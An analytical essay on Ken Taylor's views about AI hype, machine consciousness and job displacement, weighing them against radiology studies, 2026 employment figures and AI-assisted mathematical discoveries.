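Some cognitive scientists would rather use AI to build theories than start from commercial models. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, treats AI as a source of formalisms, proofs and simulations for this work. On this view, a system that merely produces humanlike output is a decoy, and people who mistake it for a mind will form a distorted view of their own minds.

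For example, suppose a psychologist proposes that people revise their beliefs by checking every combination of them for consistency. With 100 beliefs, each either true or false, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or more than a million trillion trillion. No brain could check them all, so the theory is wrong as it stands. The psychologist can work this out by hand, without needing a machine that performs well.

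Van Rooij and colleagues also offer a proof that engineers cannot expect to reach humanlike cognition by machine learning. They imagine an engineer who can sample as many examples of human behaviour as time allows and wants a program that behaves appropriately even slightly more often than chance. They prove that, given a standard assumption in computer science, no method can produce such a program in general within a practical amount of time. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected in 2024 that the proof allows human behaviour to follow almost any pattern, including patterns that no method could learn. Real behaviour may be much more orderly. That seems right, so the proof is weak evidence about what engineers can achieve with actual human data.

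The case for keeping the two projects apart does not depend on the proof, though, because confusing a product with a theory would be a mistake even if the product were perfect. But the case does not justify ignoring products. In the product-rating study, the psychologists got their first formula from a commercial language model and used Centaur to help correct it. They still had to write the formula down and test it against people's choices. The formula would also pass van Rooij's kind of check, because anyone can weigh up four ratings in their head.

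## How the distinction shaped Taylor's judgement of AI hype

At the start of the 2019 broadcast, Taylor mocked people who keep announcing conscious robots, then called AI's potential "practically unlimited", and Josh Landy replied that he was now confused.

The hype Taylor objected to was the prediction that robots are about to arrive and will be conscious, free and much smarter than us. In the Philosophy Talk blog post, he complains that "AI cheerleaders" have been promising this since the 1950s. His complaint is mainly about the timing, so it is consistent with believing that such robots will one day exist.

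He could make that point without the distinction between the two projects, but he needed it for his further claim that AI could disrupt the world "on a massive scale" even if it never replicates human consciousness. If AI were only a science of mind, it would have little effect on anyone's job until the science succeeded, which Taylor thought was a long way off. Engineers can build systems that affect jobs before then.

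Taylor's criticism of the hype is stronger for the cheerleaders' promises of conscious or free machines than for their promises of smarter ones. He said on air that we are "just fooling ourselves" if we rush to create conscious or free machines before working out what a self is. But a machine can be smarter than us at a task simply by doing it better, and building one doesn't require a theory of the self. Taylor partly concedes this in the blog post when he asks what would happen if machines could do anything we can do, only better.

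### The brain as a physical thing

When Landy said on Philosophy Talk that the brain writes better stories because there is "something special about it", Taylor teased him for sounding like a dualist, someone who thinks the mind is something more than the physical body, such as an immaterial soul. Taylor considered the brain a "hunk of meat" and thought that if meat could be conscious, chips might be too. The blog post is fairer to Landy's side, granting that someone who doesn't believe in souls can still think the brain is special because millions of years of evolution have refined it.

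Taylor's argument removes one reason for denying that machines could be conscious, namely that they are merely physical. It doesn't show that chips could produce consciousness. Meat can digest food and chips can't, however they are arranged, but both can do arithmetic. Taylor's comparison doesn't establish whether consciousness is more like digestion or arithmetic, but he needed only to deny that there was a barrier in principle.

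Schneider preferred to wait and see, and she suggested a test using brain implants. If surgeons replaced parts of the brain that underlie conscious experience with chips, and patients showed no deficits, robots built with the same chips could be conscious too. Such a test would help engineers, who otherwise have no way to check whether they have built a conscious machine. But a chip that did everything the old neurons did would presumably make the patient say that nothing had changed, whether or not that was true. Taylor thought that what matters about persons is a "bundle" of features, including freedom and selfhood, and that we don't understand these features well enough to know when a machine has them.

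### A better system for each task

In an exchange about unemployment prompted by a listener's email, Taylor said that if we handled AI badly, demand for human labour would fall practically to zero. Schneider was worried too, but thought the real problem would come with general intelligence. Taylor replied that a better system for each task would be enough to cause it. He also rejected the claim that workers can always escape the robots by learning more advanced skills, because at every level some AI would already have those skills.

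Schneider answered that professors and therapists need general intelligence, meaning an ability to "connect the dots across different topic areas". Taylor called her too optimistic and asked how many professors we need if technology can bring the best teacher to everyone. He expected many technologies to converge and make most human labour obsolete. Schneider agreed, if he meant internet and data technologies in general and not just AI.

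His professor example is better than his general argument. A collection of narrow programs, each excellent at one part of a job, still needs someone to decide which program to use and what to do when two of them disagree, which is roughly the dot-connecting Schneider had in mind. But a recorded lecture doesn't have to do everything a professor does to put professors out of work. If it saves half their teaching time and students want no more teaching than before, a university can manage with far fewer professors. So job losses depend on demand as well as on what the machines can do.

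### CheXNeXt and the radiologists

The Stanford program that Taylor rated above radiologists was CheXNeXt, which reads chest X-rays and came from Andrew Ng's group.

*Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) had compared the program with nine radiologists, three of them still in training. The program and the radiologists looked for 14 conditions in the same 420 X-rays, and a panel of three specialists decided the correct answers by majority vote. The main measure was the probability of ranking a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The program did better than the radiologists on one condition, a partial collapse of the lung (0.862 against 0.808), and worse on three, including emphysema (0.704 against 0.911). There was no statistically significant difference on the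 other ten.

Another measure supports Taylor's claim. The program's yes-or-no answers agreed with the panel's about 83 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for the fully qualified radiologists. It also finished in a minute and a half, while they averaged four hours. But all the X-rays came from a single institution, and neither the program nor the radiologists could see the patients' histories, which are known to help radiologists. Rajpurkar and colleagues called the program's performance "comparable" to that of radiologists. Taylor exaggerated, but a narrow program that rivals specialists on most of 14 conditions is still a good example of what he had in mind.

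In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 per cent over the following decade, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

Mousa gives several reasons in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. A program's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. American regulators and insurers are reluctant to let software read scans without a doctor. Radiologists also do other work, and in a 2012 study of three hospitals they spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. Faster reading can also increase demand. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists became 98 per cent more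 productive at reading CT scans within a year, and nobody lost their job. In the United States, the amount of imaging per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008.

Curtis Langlotz, one of the radiologists behind the CheXNeXt study, expects programs that detect abnormalities, as CheXNeXt does, to save about 5 per cent of the time radiologists spend reading X-rays and none on other scans (*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, 2025). He told Imaging Technology News that these programs can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are false (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026). He expects much larger savings from software that drafts reports and from letting AI clear some normal scans on its own.

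Altogether, Langlotz projects that radiologists will work 33 per cent fewer hours in five years, with a range of 14 to 49 per cent. He relied on his own judgement where he found no published evidence. He still thinks job losses are unlikely, because he expects growth in the number of scans to more than offset the hours saved.

That is less certain than he suggests. If radiologists need a third less time for the same scans, hospitals must order 50 per cent more scans to keep them equally busy, which means growth of more than 8 per cent a year for five years. Langlotz reports that the number of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, nearly doubled over the past decade, which is about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, radiologists' total hours would fall slightly. But he also says his projection is probably at the upper end, since few organisations will adopt every tool. A smaller saving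 would leave radiologists busier than they are now.

This counts against concluding that we need fewer radiologists just because a program reads X-rays better. It doesn't refute Taylor's claim that AI could make human labour obsolete by doing every task better, because AI doesn't yet do every part of a radiologist's job.

His remark about learning more advanced skills may hold up better, though for a reason he didn't give. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, warns that AI may be taking over the routine work that beginners used to learn from. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, points out that nobody can safely delegate a task to AI without understanding the task well enough to notice mistakes. If both are right, AI could make senior jobs harder to reach even if it can't do those jobs itself.

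### Owners and workers

In the passage from his essay that ArtsJournal reprinted, Taylor predicts what employers will do once machines can perform nearly any decently paid work more cheaply than people. Those who own the means of production, he writes, will feel "ever increasing pressure to discard human workers". He expects them to do so with as little hesitation as they have always shown in discarding outdated technology. His forecast is conditional ("if and when that day does arrive"), but he also says that the day is coming soon.

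On air, Taylor described another way workers could lose out. A caller from Oakland had raised the prospect of "automated feudalism", in which a few people own the machines and almost everyone else is unemployed. Taylor compared the machines to slaves. He said slavery had also harmed poor white Southerners, because they couldn't compete for certain work and had to take what they were offered. Owners of robots could likewise tell anyone who complained, "I'll just replace you by a robot", so wages could fall even if nobody was dismissed.

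American employment figures from late 2026 don't show mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, as Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. This fall overstates the improvement in the job market. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 over the year, but the labour force shrank by a million, as Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, so the number of people in work hardly changed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent, more slowly than prices.

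Taylor's account of bargaining power would predict weak hiring and falling real wages, but both have many other possible causes, and these figures don't separate out the effect of AI. Some companies, including Snap and Block, have cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturing grow. The figures show that machines still couldn't do nearly everything by the end of 2026, but they don't refute Taylor, because he gave no date for when machines would be able to.

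### Whether builders must understand the brain

Taylor's argument against the hype has a weakness. In the blog post, he doubts that we can program consciousness, creativity or compassion while we don't know how our own brains, or "wetware", produce them.

The doubt has force only if builders must understand how the brain does something before they can build a machine that does it. Under Taylor's distinction, AI as engineering doesn't require that understanding. CheXNeXt's developers, for example, adjusted nearly 70 million parameters on labelled X-rays without first working out how radiologists recognise pneumonia.

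On air, Taylor asked only why we should expect to program such things "tomorrow or the day after tomorrow". This version is easier to defend, since ignorance of the brain can make a deadline implausible without making the goal impossible. But that ignorance is still his reason for doubt, and it would have been a poor reason in the case of X-rays.

The best defence is that Taylor was talking about consciousness and compassion, which are more than the performance of a task. Engineers can't check for them the way they check whether a system has missed a tumour. Corey Kidd, who designed a health-care robot featured in the broadcast, said that we don't even know exactly what creating a conscious machine would mean. Taylor's remarks about the self and the "bundle" support this reading.

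Taylor's ignorance argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces a date for conscious machines, but a weak reason for believing that none will appear. Later in the broadcast, he discussed the television series *Westworld*, in which robots acquire the human traits that their designers tried to leave out. He was talking about fiction, but he took the danger seriously. If it is real, engineers could make a conscious machine by accident, without understanding consciousness.

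Compassion is a mixed case because it involves both comforting people, which is partly a task, and caring about them, which is not. The same broadcast described Paro, a robotic baby seal that dementia patients pet at a hospital in California. A therapist there said it helped them stay calm and start talking. The hospital can observe that effect, which doesn't depend on the seal feeling anything.

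### Creativity

Creativity is harder to fit into this defence, because people often judge creativity by what it produces. The philosopher Margaret Boden defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. Two mathematical results from 2026 meet that standard.

The first concerns Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, about as fast as the number of such pairs in a suitable grid. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

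The second is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, which came from work with the AI model Fable. The conjecture is about polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. Under the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial formula must reverse the first. Refuting it requires a formula that passes the determinant test but gives the same output for two different inputs. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

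These results were possible without anyone discovering how the brain produces creativity, and the engineers who trained the models didn't need a theory of how mathematicians have ideas. This holds even if the models borrowed their creativity from the large amount of human mathematics they had learned from. Perhaps they did, but human mathematicians also learn from other people's work.

A defender of Taylor could reply that real creativity requires an inner process like ours, or the experience of having an idea, and that the results don't show the models have either. But creativity is then no longer a separate example. If it requires experience, the doubt about creativity is the same as the doubt about consciousness. If it requires our own process, nobody can deliberately reproduce it without knowing what that process is, but engineers who want new theorems don't need to reproduce it.

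Landy said on air that machines couldn't make discoveries, a claim Taylor never made. Landy also predicted that AI would never do philosophy, make scientific discoveries or write stories better than people can. Taylor asked him how he could be "so all-fire certain of that". This was a better response than the wetware argument, and Taylor could have asked himself the same question before he put creativity on his list.
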